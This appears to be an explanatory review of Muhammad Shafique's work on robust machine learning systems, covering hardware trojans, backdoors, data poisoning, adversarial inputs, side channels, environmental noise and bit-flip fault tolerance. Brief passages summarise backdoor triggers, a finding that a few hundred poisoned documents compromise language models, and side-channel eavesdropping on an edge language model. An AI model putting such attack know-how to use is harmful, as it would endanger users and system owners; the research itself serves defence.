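# Muhammad Shafique's research on robust machine learning systems and its road map

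## What Shafique means by a robust machine learning system

Muhammad Shafique is a computer engineer who studies how machine learning systems fail once they run on real devices, and how to build them so they fail less often. He received his doctorate from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2011, became a full professor at TU Wien in Vienna in 2016 and moved to New York University Abu Dhabi in September 2020, according to his NYU Abu Dhabi profile, *Muhammad Shafique*.

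Shafique set out his view of robustness most fully in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2020), a survey in the April issue of IEEE Design & Test, a journal on the design and testing of electronics. The survey aims to gather the weaknesses of modern machine learning, the attacks and defences known at the time, and the problems still open. His co-authors were Mahum Naseer, also at TU Wien; Theocharis Theocharides and Christos Kyrkou of the University of Cyprus; Onur Mutlu and Lois Orosa of ETH Zürich; and Jungwook Choi of Hanyang University. The article reports no new experiment, so the reliability of its claims about any one attack or defence depends on earlier work.

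Some of that earlier work was Shafique's own. Hanif, Khalid and colleagues (2018) had already discussed reliability and security together in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, a four-page conference paper with the same main title, as did Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) in the similarly short *Building Robust Machine Learning Systems*. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) also ran experiments in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*. In one, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after adding noise to 3% of the training images, and the network then labelled a noisy 0 as an 8. Accuracy fell by 1.8% with the usual form of the attack, but by only 1.3% when they left the original images unchanged and added 2,100 noisy ones, which makes the tampering harder to notice. Shafique is the only person who co-wrote all four papers.

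### Networks and the devices that run them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a stored number, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation:

$$a = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\varphi$ is the function. The activation goes to the next layer. In a network that sorts images, the last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

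Training sets a network's weights. A program runs examples with known answers through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. This takes a lot of computing, so companies often outsource it to a third party in the cloud. Using the trained network on new data is called inference. In products such as cars and wearable health monitors, inference usually runs on an edge device, a machine with little memory and power located where the data is produced. Many edge devices contain an accelerator, a chip with many multiply-and-add circuits that runs networks quickly and uses little energy.

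The edge device is the most exposed part of this arrangement, since heat, weather and strangers can all reach it, and it also has the fewest resources for protection. In the abstract of the author version of the 2020 article, Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) argue that tight limits on computing, memory and energy rule out resource-intensive safeguards there. For example, a second copy of the chip takes up space and power, and encryption takes time. Later work supports this for the smallest devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites a survey that found several strong measures computationally infeasible on such hardware. These included masking, which mixes random values into a computation so that its physical traces reveal less, and TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic. Lighter measures, such as checking the software at start-up, remained workable.

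### Robustness, security and reliability

Shafique and colleagues define robustness as the property that determines a network's integrity under varying operating conditions, and the accuracy of its outputs with or without changes to the input or the network. They divide it into security and reliability. A network is secure against an attack if the attacker cannot steal information, tie up the system's resources, modify the network's parameters or feed it an incorrect input. Reliability concerns changes without an attacker, and a reliable network "does not display any changes to its output, parameters, or behavior" when its surroundings change during fabrication or deployment.

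Taken literally, these definitions have some strange consequences. Reliability requires consistency but not correctness, so a network that labels every stop sign as a speed limit, in sunshine and in fog, counts as reliable. But if a memory fault alters one weight, the network has failed because its parameters have changed, even if its outputs stay the same. The definition of security has a similar flaw. If an attacker submits a doctored image and the network still labels it correctly, the network counts as insecure because the attacker has fed it an incorrect input.

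The slips do little harm in practice, because the article's examples follow the simpler idea that a robust network keeps giving correct outputs when conditions change, whoever or whatever changed them. Theft fits this idea badly, since a network still works as well after someone copies its weights. Theft is still worth keeping on the list because a thief can use the copy to prepare adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

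There is also an engineering reason to treat attacks and accidents as threats to one property. A stored 0 that turns into a 1 does the same damage whether a cosmic ray or an attacker flipped it, so one safeguard may cover both. In what Shafique's group calls cross-layer work, engineers consider the chip, memory, network and application together to find the right place for the safeguard. NYU Abu Dhabi describes this work as a special focus of his research.

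Suppose a particle strikes a memory cell in a car's computer and flips one of the leading bits of a neural network weight, making the weight far too large. The next time the neuron adds up its products, the one from this weight dominates the sum, and the neuron outputs an enormous activation. The next layer processes this value like any other, so the error spreads to the final scores, and the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

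Engineers could have broken this chain at several points. Spare bits in the memory can detect and correct the flip, the network can cap its activations, and the driving software can treat a sign reading as unreliable if it changes from one camera frame to the next. If the particle had hit a trailing digit, the flip would probably have had no effect. An engineer who looks only at the memory cannot tell harmful flips from harmless ones and has to protect every bit equally, which takes more resources than an edge device has.

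### Where attacks enter

Shafique and colleagues trace the security problems of machine learning to outsourced training, untrusted chip factories, and attackers who can reach the system after deployment. Their table of threats shows whether each one enters during hardware design, training or inference. The version below sorts their entries by phase and simplifies the wording.

| Threat | Phase in which it enters | Among the defences listed |
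|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Hardware design | Comparing the circuit with a reference design |
| Backdoor | Training | Removing little-used neurons; further training on clean data |
| Data poisoning | Training and inference | Encrypting the data; training locally |
| Adversarial input | Inference | Filtering the input; retraining on adversarial inputs |
| Side-channel attack | Inference | Randomising the order of operations |
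| Model theft | Inference | Obfuscation; encryption |

A hardware trojan is a small malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip before it leaves the factory. It can stay inactive for years, then leak data or disrupt the system. Poisoning means slipping false or noisy examples into the training data so that the trained network makes mistakes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the network to give a wrong answer when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the defect.

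Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as power draw or running time, that let an outsider infer what the device is working on. Model theft means reconstructing a network, or the data it was trained on, from those traces or from the network's replies to many queries.

Poisoning at inference seems odd, because the network has stopped learning by then. The explanation may be that Khalid and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, call adversarial inputs "inference data poisoning attacks". The categories also overlap in the 2020 article, where poisoning is one kind of adversarial attack in the body but has a separate row in the table. The table is therefore best used as a guide to where to look first.

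Khalid and colleagues had classified the same threats by who might carry them out. They named four parties who handle a system during its life: the cloud platform, the supplier of the design or data, the manufacturer and the user. Any of them may be dishonest, alone or together with others, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ threat models. With so many possibilities, no single defence is enough. For example, training a model in-house protects against a dishonest cloud platform but not against a dishonest manufacturer.

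In the 2020 article, Shafique and colleagues introduce safety through applications in autonomous driving and healthcare, "where errors may lead to catastrophic results". By a safe system, they mean one that operates correctly in these fields. They do not ask whether the machine was given the right task. A network that ranks a hospital's patients by expected cost, when the doctors wanted a ranking by need, could meet every definition above.

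### The five open problems on security

The article ends with a road map of 14 open problems, which the authors call important "in our view" and do not rank. Three concern reliability, and six concern formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a property for every input in a stated range. The other five are about security:

1. Securing training data before it goes to an outside trainer, for instance by encrypting it, to keep it private or to limit poisoning.
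2. Obfuscating a network's settings, algorithms and design so that outsiders cannot copy them. Blurring and added noise often work poorly in practice, so the authors propose to combine several techniques and switch among them at random.
3. Ensuring the fairness of training, in the sense that the network should not lean towards particular answers. Adversarial inputs might reveal such a lean, on the authors' view that they tend to end up in the classes the network already favours.
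4. Validating that the hardware functions and behaves correctly, with formal verification under varied conditions.
5. Minimising access to side channels, either by giving the system its own memory and power supply, which is expensive, or by adding synthetic noise that cancels its physical signature.

Work on protecting training data has since split into two approaches with very different trade-offs. The purer one is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a digit-recognition network this way, with the images, labels and weights encrypted throughout. Ten passes over 4,800 images took about 49 minutes on a graphics processor, and accuracy reached 90.35%, against 90.41% for an unencrypted version. This was a success, but on a tiny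 network with fewer than 7,000 weights. For deep networks, encrypted training "remains largely underexplored", according to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), because every gradient and weight update has to be computed under encryption, which takes a lot of computation and memory.

The faster approach relies on processors that keep data encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, so that the cloud operator cannot read it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% when they trained models of roughly 41 to 43 billion weights on eight such processors. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not test whether the protection holds. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud operator but must trust the chip maker, and an untrusted manufacturer is one of the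 dangers that the 2020 road map starts from.

Neither approach does much against poisoning, although Shafique and colleagues hoped encryption would help with both poisoning and privacy. Mihara assumes a server that may try to learn the data but follows the protocol, and provides no check on one that cheats. Encryption also doesn't help if the data already contained bad examples when the owner collected it. That risk has grown as training on enormous collections of text has become common. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised language models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. It is now practical for customers who trust the chip to keep training data private at scale, but keeping poisoned examples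 out of that data remains an open problem.

Recent evidence on side channels and theft is better for the owners of networks than for their users. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) examined whether an attacker could work out all of a network's weights from its power consumption. They first simulated an attacker with unrealistically good measurements that contain no noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to extract the key of the standard cipher AES. Making a working copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a common image network with 21 layers. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. Exact recovery of all the weights under realistic conditions remains an open challenge, though approximate copies are much easier to obtain. The result is consistent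 with a remark in the 2020 article that side-channel attacks commonly assume there is no noise, and it gives some support to the idea of adding noise as a defense.

Eavesdropping on what a network is doing is far easier than stealing its weights, because a thief has to get a long series of numbers right, with early errors carrying over into later layers, while an eavesdropper only has to tell one word from another. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small language model. From the electromagnetic emissions, they identified which of 50 medical and private words the model was producing with 97.2% accuracy, and they recovered the general meaning of users' prompts. The conditions were favourable, with a fixed processor speed, short scripted replies and a probe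 directly beneath the chip. The attack still matters because it needs no access to the software, and people run language models on their own devices largely for privacy.

None of the five problems is about defending a network against adversarial inputs. This is surprising because the article discusses that threat at greater length than any other attack and says that the usual defences may fail against a strong attacker. The seven challenges that Khalid and colleagues listed in 2018 included the security of data acquisition during inference, which is where their own adversarial attacks entered the system, just after the camera. The 2020 list has no such item and mentions adversarial inputs only as a tool for finding bias. Shafique kept working on the subject and co-authored *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

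## Disturbed inputs: deliberate attacks and bad conditions

An image can mislead a neural network because someone has tampered with it or because the weather was bad. Shafique and colleagues describe both cases with nearly the same formula. For an attack, they write

$$f(x) \neq f(x + \delta x + EN) \quad \text{such that} \quad \delta x \le \epsilon$$

and for the surroundings alone

$$f(x) \neq f(x + EN)$$

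Here $x$ is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $f(x)$ is the label the network gives it. The attacker's change is $\delta x$, and $\epsilon$ limits this change so that it is too small to notice. Environmental noise, $EN$, is the disturbance that fog, poor light or the sensor adds without an attacker. In both formulas, the disturbed input gets a different label from the original.

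The notation is imprecise. Since $\delta x$ is a list of numbers, the limit has to apply to its size, which researchers often measure as the largest change to any single pixel. Neither formula includes the correct label, so a network that mislabels a sign in sunshine but labels it correctly in fog satisfies the second one. The first formula also holds when $\delta x$ is zero and the fog alone causes the error. To attribute an error to an attacker, an engineer would have to check that the network labels the sign correctly in the same fog without the attack.

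### Why small changes can matter

Shafique and colleagues argue that environmental noise has a similar effect to an attack because both push inputs across a nearby boundary between labels. A network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label. If an input is close to the edge of its region, a slight change from either source can move it into another. The authors trace the problem to poor generalisation, which means the network copes badly with inputs it did not see in training.

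A simple classifier shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and it answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. An attacker may shift each input by 0.02. By lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, the attacker makes every shift count in the same direction, and the score falls by

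$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.2$$

If each shift goes up or down at random instead, most of them cancel out. The typical movement is then only

$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.006$$

An image with a score of 0.1 is therefore easy to attack, while random noise of the same strength would have to move the score 16 times as far as it usually does to have the same effect.

The first calculation is the core of the "linear explanation" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the output. The gap between adversarial and random noise grows with the square root of the number of input values. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), a linear classifier can therefore withstand random noise even when an input lies very close to the boundary. Simulations in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness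 to adversarial perturbations* (2015) support this. With 2,500 input values, a linear classifier tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. A failure in random noise therefore needs an explanation beyond closeness to a boundary, although closeness is enough to explain a successful attack.

The two are still linked. In the example, random shifts of 0.1 per input would carry the image across the boundary less than once in a thousand tries, but those rare errors mean there is a boundary that an attacker can reach with shifts a tenth as large. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that, for image classifiers in general, if a network makes any errors on heavily noisy images, adversarial inputs are likely to exist close to the clean ones. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) describes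 resistance to noise as a matter of average performance and resistance to attack as a matter of the worst case, so a network that handles noise well on average can still be easy to attack.

The linear example explains how small changes accumulate, but it is not an accurate model of a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks do not behave linearly around an input, and that they depart from linearity most in the direction of an attack.

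Neither calculation fits fog or rotation, which change an image in structured ways. Fog changes whole areas of an image together. Raising all 1,000 inputs by 0.02 would leave the score unchanged if half the weights were positive and half negative, but would move it by 0.2, as much as under the attack, if all the weights had the same sign. A rotation moves pixels, so the resulting change depends on the picture and can be large even when the angle is small. Tests with random noise or adversarial inputs are therefore a poor guide to how a network will perform in fog.

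Attackers can use this structure too. Shafique's group has built attacks that imitate raindrops and other weather effects on a camera lens. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* includes two of them.

### Smoothing and rounding the input

In two experiments in 2018, Shafique's group tested defences that need little computation and clean up an image before the network sees it. The first used smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Averaging suits many adversarial inputs because the added noise often changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

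In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) ran three standard attacks on a VGG network, a common type of image classifier, trained on German traffic signs. Each attack was designed to cause five specific errors, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit or a left turn as a right turn. Without a filter, every attack succeeded. The researchers then tested two filters, one averaging over 4 to 64 neighbouring pixels and the other over a radius of 1 to 5 pixels. Both filters prevented the intended errors, but the network became less confident in its answers.

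Top-5 accuracy rose with smoothing until the filter covered 32 neighbouring pixels or a radius of 3, then fell as the averaging began to erase the details that distinguish one sign from another. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right sign is among the network's five highest scores, which is lenient for a car that has to act on one reading.

The filter had protected the network only because the earlier attacks ignored it. When Khalid and colleagues designed their noise with the filter in mind, the network gave the wrong labels again, with slightly lower confidence. The network and the attacks are now old, but the experiment is still a good reason to test any defence against attackers who know about it.

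The second defence was quantization, which rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. In *QuSecNets*, Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018) placed the following function in front of a small image network:

$$y = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x-t_k)}}$$

Here $x$ is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of levels, the $t_k$ are the thresholds between them and $z$ sets how abrupt each step is. With two levels there is one threshold, and the function pushes darker pixels towards 0 and brighter ones towards 1. A small change to a pixel then mostly disappears unless it moves the pixel across the threshold. One version used fixed, evenly spaced thresholds. In the other, the network learned the thresholds during training, which usually worked better.

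Accuracy on attacked images rose by 50 to 96 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 10 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the best case, fixed thresholds raised accuracy on digits from 1.48% to 97.51%, even though the attacker knew the network's design and weights. The method works better on digits because they lose little information when rounded, whereas photographs lose detail that the network needs.

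With the defence, reported accuracy under a stronger attack was 88% on digits and 54% on photographs when each pixel could change by at most 0.1, but it dropped sharply when the limit rose to 0.2. Quantization also did little against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

Another reason for caution about the 97.51% is that it may partly reflect a limitation of the attacks. The fixed version used a steepness of $z = 50$, which makes the function almost flat except near a threshold. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. Where the function is flat, the gradient almost vanishes, so these attacks can fail even when a damaging change exists.

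### Defences against a stronger attacker

Shafique and colleagues warn about strong attackers because each of the three main types of defence has a different weakness. Filtering fails when the attacker accounts for the filter. Gradient masking, which hides the network's gradient, fails because an attacker can estimate the gradient from a substitute network. Adversarial training, which retrains the network on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, can overfit, leaving the network resistant to the attacks it has seen but vulnerable to others.

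The 2025 survey also concludes that no single mechanism handles every threat. It rates adversarial training more highly, describing it as the most effective defence against attacks tailored to a particular image, though attackers can still get through with noise they prepared on other networks. Its tables list the attacks and image sets on which researchers tried each defence, which helps in finding candidates but not in ranking them. Defensive distillation, a form of gradient masking, is listed with 95.8% accuracy on digits after tests with two early attacks, although Khalid and colleagues had already noted in the quantization paper that attackers could get around it. Some rows give a best result on an image set that the row does not list.

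The survey also covers adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on an object. Defences against them have become more dependable. One defence, PatchCleanser, hides different parts of the image in turn and compares the network's answers. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs with 1,000 labels, it guarantees a correct answer for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, wherever the patch is. Accuracy without an attack is 83.9%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works, but only for patches of that kind.

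Adversarial training has worked better against faint changes spread over the whole image than the 2020 article suggested. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. By comparison, the undefended network in the quantization paper scored 0% under one of that paper's attacks.

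It also lowers accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about six points more than the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points across the CIFAR-10 models under this attack limit. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack, even with a limit half as large. Robust models still fail on a quarter to a half of attacked images, so a car that uses one needs other protection as well.

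These scores also apply only to the type of attack tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, which is possible because an attacker can steer a network towards wrong answers. The 2020 article's concern about overfitting was therefore justified, although the article understated how much adversarial training can achieve against a known type of attack.

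A robust network also does not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time on images generated to make it disagree with another model. The average for any pair is always 50%, because each person's choice must match one of the two models, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the rest.

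A better test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training makes a network's labels stable under small changes, but the boundaries between labels can still fall where no person would put them.

### Bad images without an attacker

Shafique and colleagues recommend similar remedies for environmental noise, with similar reservations. Filters can reduce it, and training on noisy images helps with the kinds of noise in the training set. More varied training data would be better, but it is hard to collect. Synthetic images can fill some gaps, though the authors doubt that any finite number can represent everything a camera might see.

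Shafique returned to the question with vision-language models, a newer kind of system that answers written questions about images. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven such models on multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA-Chemistry, the harder MMJEE-Chemistry and the mathematical MathVista. They blurred the images, lowered their contrast, rotated them by 5 to 20 degrees and cropped them towards the centre, using four strengths of each change. *BRUCE* reports no MathVista results for ChemVLM or Claude Opus 4.7.

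To summarise the damage, the authors use an index that averages four kinds of degradation:

$$RCI = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(D_{acc} + D_{cal} + D_{ent} + D_{fail}\right)$$

- $D_{acc}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that the model loses.
- $D_{cal}$ is the change in calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right.
- $D_{ent}$ is the loss of variety in the answers. It is high if, for example, a model starts answering "B" to nearly everything.
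- $D_{fail}$ reflects the severity of new errors on questions that the model had answered correctly with the clean image.

For models that do not output a confidence score, the index is the mean of the other three components. A higher value means more degradation. Equal weighting was a choice, but other weightings gave similar results, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.99.

In a separate test, the authors cropped increasing amounts of each image from one side at a time. The table gives ScienceQA accuracy, in percent, for both tests.

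| Model | Clean images | Four corruptions | Index | Cut from one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 0.073 | 71.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 0.065 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 0.100 | 70.0 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7 | 73.7 | 0.114 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 0.348 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 0.195 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 0.182 | 46.9 |

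Rehman and Shafique conclude that accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict robustness. The best evidence comes from InternVL and GPT-4.1, which tie at 85.1% on clean images. InternVL does slightly better under the four corruptions but falls 27 points behind when part of the image is missing. It shows the same weakness on MathVista, where it has the highest clean accuracy, at 71.9%, but drops to 34.4% on cut images, while GPT-4.1 barely moves from 60.2%. Clean accuracy is still somewhat useful as a guide, since the three most accurate models on ScienceQA also have the three lowest index values.

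Smaller differences deserve little weight. The authors do not state how many questions they used, but most of the percentages fit only 94 questions for ScienceQA and 46 for MMJEE. If those counts are right, the gap between InternVL and GPT-4.1 under the four corruptions is between three and four questions. The top clean score on MMJEE, 21.7%, would be only ten correct answers, so the models had little accuracy to lose, and five of the seven did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones.

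The index also has problems. LLaVA-NeXT lost no accuracy on ScienceQA, yet its index is worse than that of GPT-4.1, which lost almost five points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean MMJEE images, which leaves $D_{acc}$ undefined because its formula divides by clean accuracy. The results still list an index of 0.298 for it. The model also answered 13.6% correctly when parts of the images were missing. Rehman and Shafique reject a software error as the explanation, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But those runs used the same prompts and the same program for reading the answers, so they would have repeated any error in either.

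Multiple-choice questions make it easy to apply the same damage to every model and score the answers exactly. They can show that a model depends on a fragile part of the image, as InternVL seems to. But a model can also guess, or use information in the written question and answer options. On ScienceQA, Claude Opus 4.7 and LLaVA-NeXT did better with part of the image missing than with the whole image, so some of their correct answers probably owed little to the picture. Cutting the image can also remove the letters that label the options, so a model may work out the answer and still fail to name it. The paper reports 3,400 errors of this type.

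BRUCE applies one kind of damage at a time to a still image, while a camera in a car or a clinic may face fog, glare and a dirty lens at once. A car's camera also records many frames of the same scene, and a clinic can take a second picture, so an error on one image need not decide the outcome. When it does, the consequence can range from a needless stop to a missed pedestrian, whereas every wrong answer in an exam counts the same. Three of the seven models ran on their makers' servers and a fourth has 72 billion weights, so the results are of little use for judging the small edge devices whose protection was the goal of the 2020 article.

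## Hardware faults and how a network can survive them

A network can also fail on a perfectly clear image if the chip that runs it has a fault. Shafique and colleagues sort hardware faults into three kinds:

- A transient fault is a passing error. In a soft error, for example, a particle from a cosmic ray leaves charge in a memory cell and flips its bit. The cell still works, but a flipped weight stays wrong until the device writes it again.
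- An intermittent fault comes and goes. As a chip ages, for instance, some signals start to arrive late, and the circuit reads a wrong value.
- A permanent fault never goes away, such as a memory cell that a manufacturing flaw has left stuck at 0 or 1.

Engineers usually protect computers with redundancy. If three copies of a circuit do the same calculation, a majority vote corrects an error in any one of them. With only two copies, a disagreement reveals an error but not which copy made it. Error-correcting codes protect memory with less extra hardware than full copies would need. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

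Shafique and colleagues give Tesla's self-driving computer, which has two chips to tolerate faults, as an example of redundancy. They mention it alongside majority voting, but two chips cannot form a majority when they disagree. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) more accurately call it dual redundancy in *FT-ClipAct*, and they consider it expensive. It is usually impractical in smaller devices such as wearable monitors. Error-correcting memory adds less overhead, but the common version still takes an eighth more storage and uses some energy for every check. A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, which may be more than the code can correct.

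Many accelerators arrange their multiply-and-add units in a grid, where each unit adds its product to a running total and passes the total to the unit below. If one unit has to repeat a calculation because a signal arrived late, the whole grid has to wait. *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, by Hanif, Khalid and colleagues, describes a method called TE-Drop that avoids this delay. The circuit reads each unit's result twice, the second time half a clock cycle later. If the readings differ, the later one replaces the next unit's output, so the next unit's product is left out of the total. A neuron often adds up hundreds of products, so one missing product usually has little effect.

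### Which bit flips do harm

Software usually stores a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction:

$$w = (-1)^s \times (1+f) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

Here $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the exponent read as a whole number, and $f$ is the fraction, between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $f = 0$ and $e = 126$, or 01111110 in binary. The table shows how this weight changes depending on which bit flips.

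| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Direction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 to 1 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 1 to 0 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Last fraction bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.50000006 |

Nearly all weights are between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. A flip from 1 to 0 anywhere in the exponent only shrinks the weight towards zero, so the network loses at most one small contribution.

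Experiments support this reasoning. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in image networks and counted the flips that reduced a network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In the five networks where they compared flip directions, every flip that did this much damage changed a 0 to a 1. The number of such flips ranged from 11,019 to 1,185,964 per network.

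In most of Hong and colleagues' networks, only about half the weights had a harmful bit. This is because most networks use ReLU, an activation function that passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A huge negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU blocks. When they replaced ReLU in one network with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

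Hoang and colleagues also blame flips from 0 to 1 in the high bits. In the 2020 article, however, Shafique and colleagues write that flips from 1 to 0 have a more drastic effect, and they suggest stronger error correction for the more critical flips. They cite a four-page conference paper from 2018 by Hanif, Khalid and others. All five of its authors later co-wrote the book chapter that describes TE-Drop. There, Hanif and colleagues report from the same study that in AlexNet, an early image network, flips from 0 to 1 caused errors and flips from 1 to 0 hardly affected accuracy. Shafique and colleagues therefore appear to have reversed the finding in the 2020 article.

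Number formats do not explain the difference. Many chips store weights as integers in which −1 is all 1s, so flips from 1 to 0 can badly damage small negative weights. But flips from 0 to 1 can damage small positive weights just as badly, so neither direction would be much worse overall. An engineer who followed the article's advice with ordinary floating-point weights would protect against the wrong flips.

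### Cutting off oversized activations

Since the harmful flips produce enormous activations, a network can defend itself by refusing to pass them on. FT-ClipAct does this by replacing ReLU with a version that has an upper limit $T$. If a neuron's sum is $z$, its activation $a$ becomes

$$a = z \ \text{ when } z \text{ lies between } 0 \text{ and } T, \qquad a = 0 \ \text{ for any other } z$$

The method has three steps:

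1. Run part of the validation data, a set of examples kept apart from training, through the healthy network and record the largest activation in each layer.
2. Replace ReLU in every layer with the limited version, using the recorded maximum as the first value of $T$.
3. Lower $T$ in each layer to the value that best protects accuracy across a range of fault rates.

To compare thresholds in the third step, Hoang and colleagues plot accuracy against the fault rate and measure the area under the curve. They scale both axes so that an area of 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every rate. As $T$ decreases from the maximum, the area rises because the network blocks more faulty values, then falls steeply when the network starts to block healthy ones. The search divides the range into three equal parts, tests the four endpoints, keeps the part or parts next to the best endpoint, and repeats. The search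 changes no weights and needs no training data, which the maker of a device may not have.

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and VGG-16 with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, simulating random bit flips in the memory that holds the weights. Without faults, AlexNet scored 72.8% and VGG-16 scored 82.8%. At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, AlexNet averaged 69.36% over 50 runs with clipping and 51.16% without it. At 10⁻⁵, clipping raised the accuracy of VGG-16 by 68.92 percentage points. The unprotected VGG-16 must then have scored 14% or less, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

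The runs behind those averages differed widely. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ flips about 16 of them. In floating point, only one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, so many runs avoid serious damage while a few fail badly. Even at a tenth of that rate, the unprotected AlexNet's accuracy fell to 13.66% in its worst run, while the worst run with clipping stayed close to the fault-free accuracy. For a safety-critical device, the worst run may matter more than the average.

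Clipping did less well in later tests by another group. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the group's own method on CIFAR-10. At a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, clipping left VGG16 with 61.63% accuracy and the deeper ResNet50 with 52.47%, against 93.57% and 95.03% without faults. *FitAct* attributes the loss to using one threshold for a whole layer. The normal maximum varies widely from neuron to neuron, so a threshold high enough for the most active neurons lets faulty values through in less active ones.

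FitAct gives each neuron its own limit and adjusts the limits in an extra round of training. At the same fault rate, it kept VGG16's accuracy at 90.28% and ResNet50's at 84.81%. The extra round requires training data and took up to 21 minutes in these tests. FitAct also increased the running time for each answer by 5 to 11% and memory use by at most 6%.

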